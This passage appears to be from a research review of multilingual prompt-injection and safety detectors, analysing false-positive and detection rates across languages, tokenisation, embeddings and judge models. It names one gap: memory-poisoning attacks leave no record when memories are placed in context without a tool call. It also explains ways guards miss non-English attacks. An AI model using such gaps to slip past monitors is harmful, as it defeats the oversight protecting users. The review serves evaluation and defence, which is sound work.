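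The random forest's AUROC of 0.990 also means little, because the 2,520 sessions contain only 22 distinct combinations of the 19 features. In cross-validation, 99.88% of the test sessions had an exact copy in the training data, and a lookup table of the 22 combinations matched the forest's AUROC. When Leong held out whole combinations, accuracy fell to 76.2%, the same as always answering "attack".

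The monitor also misses any retrieval that the agent doesn't make through a tool call. In a design like that of Hermes, the software places memories in the context, so no call appears in the log. Leong compared the two arrangements with a version of MINJA on GPT-4.1. All 80 successful attacks left a record of the poisoned memory being returned when the agent fetched memories through a tool, but none of the 141 successful attacks did when the software supplied them.

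The 141 successes came from only nine distinct poisoned texts, so they are a much smaller sample than they appear. The test had 36 nominal scenarios, but one of the settings that distinguished them had no effect, which left 12 distinct texts with three labels each. Treating the trials as independent gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of such attacks that leave a record. Counting each of the nine texts once raises the bound to 30%, which is the figure Leong uses.

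## Why can the false-positive rate rise on non-English text?

The same kind of harmless text may score quite differently in another language, so a threshold calibrated on English may give a different false-positive rate there. The rate can rise sharply because the threshold sits in the upper tail of the benign scores, where a modest upward shift moves many more texts across it.

Suppose benign English texts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An FPR of 1% then requires a threshold of 2.326. If injected English texts have a mean score of 3 and the same standard deviation, the detector catches 75% of them. The table applies the same threshold to other languages.

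| Scores in the other language | FPR | TPR | AUROC within the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores 1 higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All scores 2 higher | 37% | 99.6% | 0.983 |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Benign scores 1.5 times as spread out | 6.0% | 75% | 0.952 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when benign and injected scores shift by the same amount. TPR at 1% FPR also stays the same if testers choose a new threshold for each language. Pooling the languages lowers the AUROC, to 0.93 for equal numbers of texts in English and in the language whose scores are shifted up by 2, but the operator can't tell from the pooled figure which language caused the drop. The operator needs the FPR in each language at the threshold in use.

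A pooled FPR is not enough either. If 1% of benign traffic is in the language whose scores are shifted up by 2, the overall FPR rises only from 1% to about 1.4%, even though the detector flags more than a third of the harmless texts in that language.

### A script that appears mainly in attacks

A trained classifier can use any feature that separates the two labels in its training data, including the script a text is written in. Suppose a developer translates attacks into other languages but leaves nearly all the harmless text in English, so that 2% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless texts use a certain script. The script then multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. A harmless text that would otherwise score 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 1, for a score of 0.83. This assumes that the classifier weighs the script independently of the content.

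*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this failure in an early version of a general safety guard. Its developers had translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard gave near-maximum scores to harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by also translating matched harmless prompts, so every language appeared under both labels. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it comes from a general guard and doesn't measure how often an injection detector makes this error.

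Training data can also associate non-English text with harmless labels. In the released training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, 45.4% of the English records are harmful, compared with 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean records. A classifier trained on that mixture could learn to give text in those scripts lower scores.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two downloadable injection detectors on 284 attacks and 177 benign texts in English, Arabic and Sorani Kurdish, which is written in a form of the Arabic script.

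| Detector | Rate | English | Kurdish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | FPR | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| | TPR | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | FPR | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | TPR | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Outside English, ProtectAI v2 flags harmless texts about as often as attacks, so its flags don't help distinguish the two. If the scores are roughly normal, these rates imply that in Kurdish the benign scores rose by about 4 standard deviations relative to the threshold, and the attack scores by only about 2. A higher threshold could correct an equal shift in both groups, but it is unlikely to be enough here because the gap between them narrowed. Prompt Guard 2 has a stable false-positive rate, but only because it flags almost nothing in any language.

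The percentages fit benign sets of 97 English, 40 Kurdish and 40 Arabic texts. If 39 of 40 Kurdish texts were flagged, the true FPR is almost certainly above 85%, so chance can't explain the result. But if those sizes are right, the Kurdish and Arabic sets are not complete translations of the English one, and some of the gap could come from differences in topic.

The link between script and label is only one possible cause. ProtectAI v2 also flagged most of Liu's τ-bench records, which are in English, so it may flag anything unlike its training data. Its base model, DeBERTa-v3, was trained on English text and may barely be able to process Kurdish.

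The cleanest test would be to train the same detector twice, once with only the attacks translated and once with both the attacks and the benign text translated, and compare the false-positive rates on benign text in those languages. Two easier tests need no training. A researcher could rewrite the benign Kurdish sentences in Latin letters, which changes the script but not the language, or shuffle the letters within each sentence. If the shuffled sentences score just as high, the detector is responding to the characters rather than their meaning in the sentence.

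### Text that splits into more tokens

Language models read text as tokens, and their tokenisers' vocabularies come mainly from widely used languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) describes fertility, the average number of tokens per word, as the usual measure of tokenisation. Rassul and Rashid found that Kurdish text needed 3.87 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's cl100k tokeniser and 2.33 times as many on o200k.

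This affects any detector with a limited input length. An English message of 500 tokens fits into a single window of 512. At a ratio of 3.87, its Kurdish translation has about 1,935 tokens and needs four windows. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each window, the FPR for the whole message is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

At a ratio of 2.33, the translation needs three windows and the FPR rises to 3.0%, even if the scores for single windows don't change. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector for web pages that scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score for the page. Overlap adds windows, but the FPR rises less than the formula predicts because neighbouring windows share text.

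Truncation lowers the FPR instead. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens covers the whole English message but about a quarter of the Kurdish one. It has less text that could trigger a false alarm, and it misses any injection further on. Long texts can also be excluded from a test. One detector that Chen and colleagues tested could not process nearly 12% of the HTML pages because they exceeded its length limit, and its published rates exclude them. If a language needs more tokens, more of its pages will be excluded.

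Splitting words into many pieces may also make the text harder for a model to interpret. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that noise such as spacing errors lowered average performance by 0.21 in non-English languages and by 0.15 in English. This is probably because a small error breaks a familiar word into meaningless fragments. Such splitting would make a detector's scores less accurate, but the FPR could either rise or fall.

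Rassul and Rashid's detector, AgentShield, caught up to 6.4 percentage points fewer Kurdish attacks than English ones. They suggest token splitting as one likely reason but did not test the cause, and the gap is in detection, not false positives. AgentShield gives the agent fake tools and fake credentials, and checks values such as account numbers against an approved list. It raises an alarm when the agent uses one of the fakes or an unapproved value, and never reads the text itself. An agent that ignores a Kurdish instruction triggers no alarm, so the gap may be partly because agents followed fewer Kurdish attacks.

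Other details also weaken the explanation. The 6.4 points come from repeated trials with GPT-4o-mini in two of the four simulated workplaces, while the main results for that model, 45.3% and 34.4%, are 10.9 points apart. GPT-4o-mini uses the o200k tokeniser, so the relevant ratio is 2.33, not 3.87. Attacks that mixed English and Kurdish had the lowest detection rate on that model, 32.8%, although they should need fewer tokens than attacks entirely in Kurdish. The difference between 32.8% and 34.4% is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more tokens mean less detection.

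AgentShield's FPR of 0% in Kurdish and Arabic is also an inference from its design. The false-alarm test ran AgentDojo's 97 English tasks five times each. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm, but counting each task once gives an upper bound of about 3% on the FPR. An agent working in Kurdish might misread a request and call the wrong tool, or write a name in a form that the approved list doesn't contain, and either could raise a false alarm.

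Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer counter-evidence from language models' refusals. They estimated how much harder each harmful prompt was for models to handle safely in each of nine languages than in English. That difficulty was almost uncorrelated with the relative number of tokens (correlation 0.011). However, their estimate excludes any difficulty that affects a language as a whole, and splitting text into more tokens probably causes difficulty of that kind. The result is therefore stronger evidence against an effect on particular prompts than against an effect on all Kurdish text.

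A researcher could isolate the effect of the number of windows by comparing benign Kurdish and English documents that fill the same number. If their false-positive rates match, the extra windows explain the gap between translations of the same text. Testing how tokenisation affects the detector's interpretation takes more work, because it requires detectors that differ only in their tokeniser.

### Text that a language model finds improbable

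A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

so a text of improbable tokens has a high perplexity. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, explain why attacks might score high: some of them contain strings found by automated search, which hardly resemble ordinary writing. But when they measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older model, benign prompts and injections were nearly inseparable. They don't report results by language.

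GPT-2 learned mostly from English, so it should assign lower probability to harmless text in most other languages. That would raise the scores of benign and injected texts alike and increase the FPR at a threshold set on English text. This mechanism is plausible, but testing it still requires measuring the FPR on benign text in several languages.

Token splitting complicates the prediction because perplexity is based on an average per token. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of e⁻¹². If the word is two tokens, the average negative log-probability is 6 per token and the perplexity is e⁶, about 403. If it is six tokens, the average is 2 and the perplexity is about 7.4. Later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so text in a heavily split language can have low perplexity per token even when the model gives its words low probabilities.

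A test could score the same benign texts in several languages, both per token and per character, first with an English-centred model and then with one that has learned the other languages well. If the gap in false-positive rate between languages disappears with the second model, the first model's limited training in those languages caused it. If the gap depends mostly on whether the score is per token or per character, the tokeniser caused it.

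### Embeddings that group texts by language

If embeddings group texts by language as well as by content, a harmless Arabic message may lie far from its English equivalent. An anomaly score that measures distance from benign English texts will rise, and so will the false-positive rate. A score that measures similarity to English attacks will fall, giving fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

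Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) measured a fall of this kind in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. Their detector scores each prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. They translated the test prompts with M2M100, an open translation model. These are the results on a benchmark of mainly injections and standard jailbreaks.

| Language | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
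|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.1% | 98.1% | 0.829 |
| Russian | 43.9% | 81.6% | 0.785 |
| Arabic | 29.0% | 69.9% | 0.765 |

An FPR of 80% is too high for deployment, but the direction of the change is clear. By the same normal approximation as before, Arabic lowered benign scores by about 1.4 standard deviations and attack scores by about 1.6. This is close to the simple case in which all scores shift together, and the AUROC fell by only 0.064 while the FPR fell by 51 points. Google's translations into Arabic gave an FPR of 45.8%, so part of the drop comes from the translation. The 13,811 prompts come from the same collection as this benchmark, and a shared style may have raised the English scores in particular.

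When Alanova and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language to keep the FPR at or below 1%, the detector caught 25.6% of attacks in English and 20.1% in Arabic. The detector therefore kept most of its limited ability to rank attacks above benign prompts after translation. But this depends on the embedding model. With multilingual-e5-large, the detector caught 24.4% of attacks in English but only 4.8% in Chinese, so a new threshold would recover little.

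A shift in similarity does no harm if it is smaller than the gap between the classes. *HaloGuard 1.0* used embeddings to find cases where a model refused to translate a text. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95 against a set of standard refusal phrases, and genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.72 leaves room for a moderate shift in either direction. Injection detectors are unlikely to have such a wide gap, because the refusal phrases already included several languages and refusals are much more alike than injections.

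For MEMSAD, whether the FPR rises or falls depends on where the languages differ. A language mismatch in the calibration set should raise the FPR, as unrelated queries did. But if only the user's new memories are in another language, they should be less similar to past queries, which should lower the FPR.

A researcher can test for language grouping using only harmless texts. They would embed the same texts in several languages, subtract each language's average embedding, and recalculate the scores. If the gap in FPR closes, language differences had shifted the embeddings and caused the gap. If the gap remains, the embedding model represents the meaning of the texts less well in some languages.

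### A judge that treats a change of language as suspicious

A language model acting as a judge usually gets its instructions in English. If the text then switches to another language, the judge may treat the switch as a sign of an attack. This would raise the false-positive rate on forwarded emails and quotations in other languages, on bilingual pages, and perhaps on pages entirely in another language.

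There is some basis for treating a switch of language as a sign of injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, most of whose injections come from real websites, 24.4% of the injections share no language with the page around them, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. But ordinary pages mix languages too. Chen and colleagues recorded more than one language for about 17% of the pages, not counting the injection. If one page in 1,000 carries an attack and clean pages mix languages equally often, there are about 170 clean pages with mixed languages for every attacked page. A switch of language may justify a closer look, but a judge that flagged every switch would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

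The judges in that test all used the same English instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest F1, flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the clean pages, depending on the page format. The paper doesn't report FPR by page language, and the overall FPR can't show whether the rate was higher on non-English pages. At least 21% of the test pages contain no English, so an overall FPR of about 14% could mean that the judge flagged 14% of clean pages in every language, or that it flagged 10% of clean pages with English and 30% of the rest.

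Results from a related task, detecting machine-written text, hint that mixing languages on a page may raise the false-positive rate (FPR). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors with thresholds set for a 1% FPR on benchmark text. On control web pages, one detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Both rates are somewhat too high, because any machine-written text among the controls counts as a false positive. The result is a reason to test injection judges on bilingual pages, but it doesn't estimate their FPR, because the detector was built for a different task.

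Language models differ in whether they become stricter or more lenient outside English. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 combinations of model and settings on harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 of them gave unsafe responses more often in English than in less widely used languages. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The test contained no harmless prompts, so these models may have recognised harm better in Bengali or may simply have refused more of everything. A judge that flagged more of everything in Bengali would have a higher FPR there, but a test on attacks alone would make it look like the better detector.

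To test whether a language mismatch between instructions and text raises the FPR, a researcher could give a judge the same benign texts in English and Kurdish, with instructions in English and then in Kurdish. If the mismatch causes the false positives, the FPR will be high whenever the two languages differ, including for English text under Kurdish instructions. If the judge instead handles Kurdish badly, Kurdish text will have the higher FPR under both sets of instructions. Adding texts that switch language halfway would show whether a change within the text also raises the FPR.

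## What has been measured across languages?

The most direct way to test whether a threshold set on English text holds in another language is to run the injection detector on harmless texts that people wrote in that language and count how many score above the threshold. None of the studies below runs exactly this test. Most translate English prompts, and some evaluate guards against harmful content in general.

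Of the results already described, Rassul and Rashid's is the closest to this test. ProtectAI v2 flagged nearly all of their harmless Kurdish texts, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none. For memory injection, *Hidden in Memory* has too few documents in each language to establish a rate.

### One threshold for four languages

Alanova and colleagues used a single threshold for English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Their detector flags a prompt if its similarity to any unsafe English prompt in the detector's collection is at least 0.66. They say they calibrated this threshold on English validation data, aiming for an FPR of about 1%. They then translated four English benchmarks into the other three languages, once with Google Translate and once with the open model M2M100, and did not correct any translation errors.

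The first two benchmarks in the table contain mainly injections and standard jailbreaks, and the other two contain harmful requests of many kinds. All the figures are false positive rates.

| Benchmark | Translator | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | M2M100 | 80.1% | 43.9% | 37.9% | 29.0% |
| | Google | | 55.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | M2M100 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
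| | Google | | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JailbreakBench | M2M100 | 55% | 36% | 37% | 32% |
| | Google | | 39% | 46% | 37% |
| Aegis 2.0 | M2M100 | 11.8% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| | Google | | 7.4% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The single threshold missed the 1% target on all four benchmarks in English and on three of the four in every translation. By these figures, it met the target in at most 6 of the 24 combinations of benchmark, language and translator, although the paper claims that it keeps to strict limits in most cross-lingual settings.

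Translation lowered the FPR in every case, the opposite of its effect on ProtectAI v2. It also lowered detection, so the FPR alone would make the detector look better in Arabic than in English. On prompt-injection-safety, the share of attacks caught fell from 98% in English to between 70% and 91% in translation, and on JailbreakBench from 80% to between 48% and 70%. On Aegis 2.0, the detector caught only 29% in English and 20% to 26% in translation.

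The JailbreakBench rates in the table are uncertain by almost ten points either way because that benchmark has only 100 benign prompts. The paper describes samples of 500 benign prompts for the other benchmarks, but at least some rates must come from a larger set, because the Russian FPR of 0.12% (which rounds to 0.1%) is less than one prompt in 500. The paper doesn't state the threshold used for the table's rates, but most of them are consistent with a threshold of 0.66 when compared with its results for other thresholds.

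The exception is safe-guard-prompt-injection, where five of the six FPRs for translated text are probably too low. Alanova and colleagues also ran the detector with only part of its collection of unsafe prompts. Adding prompts can only raise a text's highest similarity or leave it unchanged, so the FPR can't fall at a fixed threshold. Yet when the collection grew from 75% to its full size, the FPR for M2M100's Russian translation fell from 0.60% to 0.12%, and four other rates also fell. The five lower rates match those the paper gives elsewhere for a threshold of 0.70. In another of its tables, the threshold for a 1% FPR is between 0.656 and 0.667 for the six translations, so at 0.66 all of them should have an FPR of about 1%.

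The threshold therefore suits little beyond the translated prompts of one benchmark. It is hard to see how it came from English validation data. Those data came from the training split of prompt-injection-safety, and even a threshold of 0.79 gave an FPR of 1.3% on that benchmark's English test prompts.

A single threshold failed more because of differences between benchmarks than because of differences between languages. In English alone, the threshold for a false positive rate of about 1% ranged from 0.68 on safe-guard-prompt-injection to 0.81 on JailbreakBench. Within any one benchmark, translation lowered the required threshold by between 0.01 and 0.08. Calibrating on the wrong kind of English prompt could therefore cause a larger error than ignoring the language.

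The choice of translator can affect the FPR more than the choice of language. On prompt-injection-safety, the FPRs for the two Arabic translations differ by almost 17 points, while those for M2M100's Russian and Arabic translations differ by 15. A likely reason for the gap between translators is that the better translation stays closer in meaning to the English original, and so to the English collection. Differences in FPR between languages therefore partly reflect translation quality.

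One headline result probably overstates how much translation hurt the detector. In the main text, the AUROC on safe-guard-prompt-injection falls from 0.993 in English to between 0.847 and 0.884 in translation. A later table gives 0.977 to 0.991 for the same detector, benchmark and translations. The lower figures are within about 0.002 of the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR at a threshold of 0.70, which is what an AUROC calculation returns from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The higher figures are probably correct, which would mean that the detector still almost always ranked a translated attack above a translated harmless prompt on this benchmark. At a 1% FPR, it caught 92% of attacks in English and 79% to 88% in translation.

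### When only the user's request changes language

Comparisons between languages usually also change other things, such as the topic, style and tools. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, held almost everything except the language fixed. They studied guards that read the user's request, what the agent has done so far and each tool call it proposes, then allow or block the call before it runs.

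The researchers used 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the agent's reasoning, the tool outputs and the proposed calls in English. The action is the same in every language, so if a guard changes its verdict, a different label can't be the reason. A language model translated the requests. The researchers read German and Turkish themselves, but relied on back-translation and two other models to check Swahili and Amharic.

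The study tested 19 guards, most of them general-purpose models acting as judges. These judges scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a score of 0.5 or more blocked the step. Other researchers trained TS-Guard and ShieldAgent specifically to judge agents' actions. The table shows each guard's FPR in English and how many percentage points that rate changed in each other language.

| Guard | English FPR | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
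|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B (self-hosted) | 32.4% | +0.6 | +0.2 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| TS-Guard | 7.1% | +3.6 | +1.0 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
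| ShieldAgent | 43.8% | −7.6 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These shifts are far smaller than ProtectAI v2's jump in Kurdish. For several guards, the FPR in English is the more pressing problem, since a judge that blocks a third of safe steps is unusable even in English. TS-Guard is an exception, because its FPR rises from 7.1% in English to 10.7% in German, which means about 50% more false alarms.

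The direction tends to depend on the guard's size. Among open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, the large shifts are towards blocking more safe steps. All the statistically significant losses in detection are in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54.0% of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 points fewer in Amharic, while its FPR barely moved. ShieldAgent fits neither pattern, as it blocked fewer safe steps in every other language and caught about as many unsafe ones. (It judges everything up to the proposed call, so its error rates are only roughly comparable with the others.)

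A stable false positive rate can also hide many changed verdicts. ShieldAgent reversed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, though some of those reversals cancelled out in the totals. When the guard newly blocks one harmless task and newly allows another, the rate stays the same, but the user whose task is blocked is still worse off.

### Why Amharic stands out

Amharic produced the largest rise in FPR for all four general-purpose guards at the top of the table, and the largest loss in detection for Nemotron Nano 9B. Its status as a low-resource language doesn't explain this alone, because the classification that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used puts Swahili in the same class, and Swahili reversed many verdicts but not consistently towards blocking.

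Amharic is the only one of the five languages written in a non-Latin script. A guard might treat the script itself as suspicious, but the script could also make names harder to match. Two names in the requests, Charlie and Sarah, became Charlyn and Sara when translated back from Amharic, which suggests that the translations spelled names in Amharic letters. If so, a guard that checks whether an email is going to the person the user named would have to match a name across two scripts, because the tool calls still had the names in Latin letters. It doesn't have to do this in Swahili.

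Translation errors are another possible explanation. The main checking model classified 57 of 58 Swahili requests as equivalent to the English, but only 51 of 58 Amharic ones. The researchers repaired four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner". Checks by a language model may also be unreliable. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0*, a language model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts, although manual review and a check for refusals found them accurate.

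Testing one language can't separate the effects of script, rarity and translation quality. Adding a widely used language in another script, such as Russian or Japanese, would partly separate them, and a fluent reader of Amharic could fairly easily determine whether the translation contains errors.

### Is it the language or just the wording?

Translating a request also rewords it, and a guard might react to any change in wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore reworded the same requests in English in six ways: with typing errors, different vocabulary, terse phrasing, long and polite phrasing, casual phrasing, and paraphrases written by a person. As a baseline for noise, they also changed only the spacing in another version, which reversed 4.5% of TS-Guard's verdicts.

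For general-purpose guards, rewording in English raised the rate of reversed verdicts by at most 1.4 points over this baseline. Translation generally raised it more. In ShieldAgent, rewording added 3.5 points and translation added 7.7. In TS-Guard, the increases were 1.4 and 3.4 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that guards are more sensitive to language than to wording.

That summary is fair for the reversals but less well supported for the FPR. Polite, wordy English lowered the FPR of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points, while its largest shift under translation was 2.5 points. The same English style raised Qwen 3.5 9B's FPR by 3.0 points, more than any translation did. But for Nemotron 3.5 30B and Gemma 4 26B, the shifts under translation were clearly larger. So an operator who compares English and Turkish traffic could mistake an effect of politeness for an effect of language,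 at least for some guards.

The 1,220 steps also contain only 58 distinct requests, and some of those account for much of the change. For one Turkish request about hotels in Paris, the share of its 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%, or about 21 more steps. If all of those were safe, this request would account for 2.4 points of the 2.8-point rise in the Turkish FPR.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they resampled the 589 recorded agent runs rather than the 58 requests, and many runs share a request. About half of the combinations of guard and language show a statistically significant shift in false positive rate or true positive rate, but some of these shifts might not be significant in a stricter analysis. Testing new requests would be a better check than doing more runs of the same ones.

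### What the unchanged English text does to the result

The test helps assess one of the proposed mechanisms, that a judge treats a change of language as suspicious. In about 60% of steps, the agent's English reasoning or history restates most of the request. In the rest, the translated request is the guard's only source for what the user wanted. Gemma 4 26B and Nemotron 3.5 30B, which blocked more safe steps in translation, changed more verdicts on these steps. For the self-hosted Gemma, the increase over the noise baseline was 2.8 points on these steps, and there was no increase where the English restated most of the request.

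TS-Guard and Nemotron Nano 9B changed more verdicts where the English did restate the request. A mismatch between the request and the agent's reasoning may cause this. The researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the data, and neither has been tested separately. Poorer comprehension of the non-English request could also explain the pattern in Gemma.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's results didn't change at all across languages. Its verdicts on all the original steps also stayed the same when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request from its input, so on this benchmark it could judge each call from the English record of the agent's work. Its unchanged results are therefore weak evidence of robustness to language. The test included no tool outputs in Amharic, so it gives little indication of how the model would judge them.

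The study translated only the user's request, which limits it as evidence about injection detectors. Translating the request can't affect a small classifier that reads only tool outputs. A judge that also receives the request would often have to read Amharic emails and documents when the user speaks Amharic, and its FPR could then change by much more than the five points measured here.

### Training data with both labels in every language

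*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard that screens prompts for harmful content in general, so its errors are not injection-detection errors. After an early version flagged harmless Chinese sentences, the developers set out to remove the link between a prompt's script and its label, then measured false alarms in several language groups.

The prompts were first written in English, in pairs on the same topic. One prompt in each pair asks for something harmful, and the other uses similar vocabulary for a legitimate purpose. For example, a harmful request about arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. Models then translated both prompts into 46 other languages, with instructions to preserve the original tone, because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the overly formal style of machine translation.

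Each harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations went into the same split of the data. If the harmful prompt had been in the training set and the harmless one in the test set, a good score could have reflected familiarity with the topic.

The translating models refused some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% in each language, which made it difficult to balance harmful and safe prompts perfectly. The paper describes the balance as roughly one to one in each language, but its breakdown gives a harmful share of between 25% and 36% for every non-English group. Each language still has many prompts under both labels.

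HaloGuard's developers used PolyGuardPrompts as an outside test. It has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses in 17 languages, or about 1,700 per language. Some of the text is machine translation that people checked, and some is native text from real multilingual conversations with language models. The published rates combine the two kinds of text. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each category of harm, but not for each language.

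| Language group | FPR, 0.8B model | Missed, 0.8B model | FPR, 4B model | Missed, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

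The paper presents this table as an internal evaluation, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, and treats the smaller model's matching average F1 of 86.1 on both as reassuring. They are probably the same evaluation. Weighting each language group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, which covers 17, reproduces all the table's averages to within rounding. The table also has no row for African languages, which PolyGuardPrompts doesn't include. If the evaluations are the same, the "Indic" group contains only Hindi, "Southeast Asian" only Thai and "Arabic-script" only Arabic, so these rates may not apply to languages such as Tamil or Vietnamese.

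Whether over-blocking is worse in other languages depends on the English baseline. Compared with the English row in the same table, Hindi and Thai have far higher FPRs, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have almost the same FPR, and the European group has a lower one. The paper's discussion instead compares the other languages with English FPRs of 4.3% and 2.4%, and concludes that over-blocking is several times worse in every group. The 4.3% comes from seven other English benchmarks, which use different prompts.

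This is some evidence that a non-Latin script doesn't have to raise the FPR when the training data contain it under both labels. But the table has no row for the early version, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the balanced data.

### Why Hindi and Thai failed

By the developers' own figures, the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have larger harmful shares (28.7% and 30.1%) than the European group (26.7%) and the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%), both of which did far better. The developers nevertheless say that the Indic and Southeast Asian shares are the smallest, and attribute the high rates to thin training data. A small harmful share should in any case teach a classifier to flag less. The paper also mentions that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the most data held back from training, which is a more plausible cause, but nobody has tested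 it by training on the missing data.

Raising the smaller model's threshold until its Hindi FPR matched the English 22% would cut the share of harmful Hindi prompts it catches from 94% to roughly 63%. The 63% estimate uses the same normal approximation as in the previous section, under which the model's average scores for harmful and harmless prompts are about 3.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.1 in Hindi.

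The larger HaloGuard model doesn't appear to separate harmful from harmless text in Hindi any better than the smaller one. Its false positive rate is eight percentage points lower, but its miss rate is 9.3%, compared with 5.8% for the smaller model. A slightly higher threshold on the smaller model would produce about the same result. HaloGuard is bad at making this distinction in Hindi, and users notice the false alarms rather than the misses.

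Averaging across languages hides most of this. The smaller model's mean FPR over the 17 languages is 23.9%, close to its rate in English, and its average F1 is level with that of PolyGuard Ministral, which is ten times its size. The PolyGuard comparison reports only F1, so it doesn't show whether those models have the same trouble with Hindi.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their 4-billion-parameter guard for six languages flags fewer than half as many harmless prompts as the strongest open guard. That could be a real advance, but the new guard could still be worse in some of the six languages. Developers often summarise a multilingual guard with a single ratio like this one, but an operator needs the false positive rate for each language and the number of harmless prompts used to measure it.

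### Bilingual web pages and machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text also make different errors in different languages, and researchers have run them on a large amount of native text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses web pages from before 2022 as controls, since language models had written very little of the web by then. People wrote these pages for their own readers rather than translating them for a test. The researchers score bilingual pages as English, so an English detector also has to handle the other language on the page.

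If a detector raises more false alarms on bilingual pages than on English-only ones, the cause may be the kind of site rather than the language. Hotel chains and online shops are more likely than local newspapers to mix languages, and their pages often repeat the same descriptions, notices and product fields. A detector could wrongly flag such formulaic text as machine-written even if it were all in English.

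Templates also cause one mistake to be counted many times. The researchers sampled websites, then pages within each site, averaging about ten pages per site. They included all of the roughly 900 most central sites in each snapshot of the web. If a site's standard text triggers the detector, all its sampled pages may become false positives, and the same site can add more in the next snapshot. The number of independent examples is therefore closer to the number of sites than to the number of pages.

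The template may determine which group a page belongs to. The study takes its language labels from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplied the pages, but extracts the main text separately. A page with a German article and an English menu could therefore count as bilingual even though the detector receives mostly German text.

In the study, the detector Open Pangram had fewer false positives than another detector, Binoculars, on government and university sites but more on .com sites. The researchers therefore estimate false-positive rates separately by language, type of domain, length of text and how central the site is in the web's network of links. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the machine-written text in the non-English part of a benchmark, so they didn't run it on pages without English. Evidently, a detector can fail outside English by missing most machine-written text as well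 as by raising too many false alarms.

Comparing the English and bilingual pages of the same websites would remove much of the difference in templates. Counting each site once would show whether a few large sites produce most of the false alarms. Tests of injection detectors on multilingual web pages should include both checks, because a tool that fetches pages will repeatedly encounter the same templates.

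## What can an English-only or translated benchmark show?

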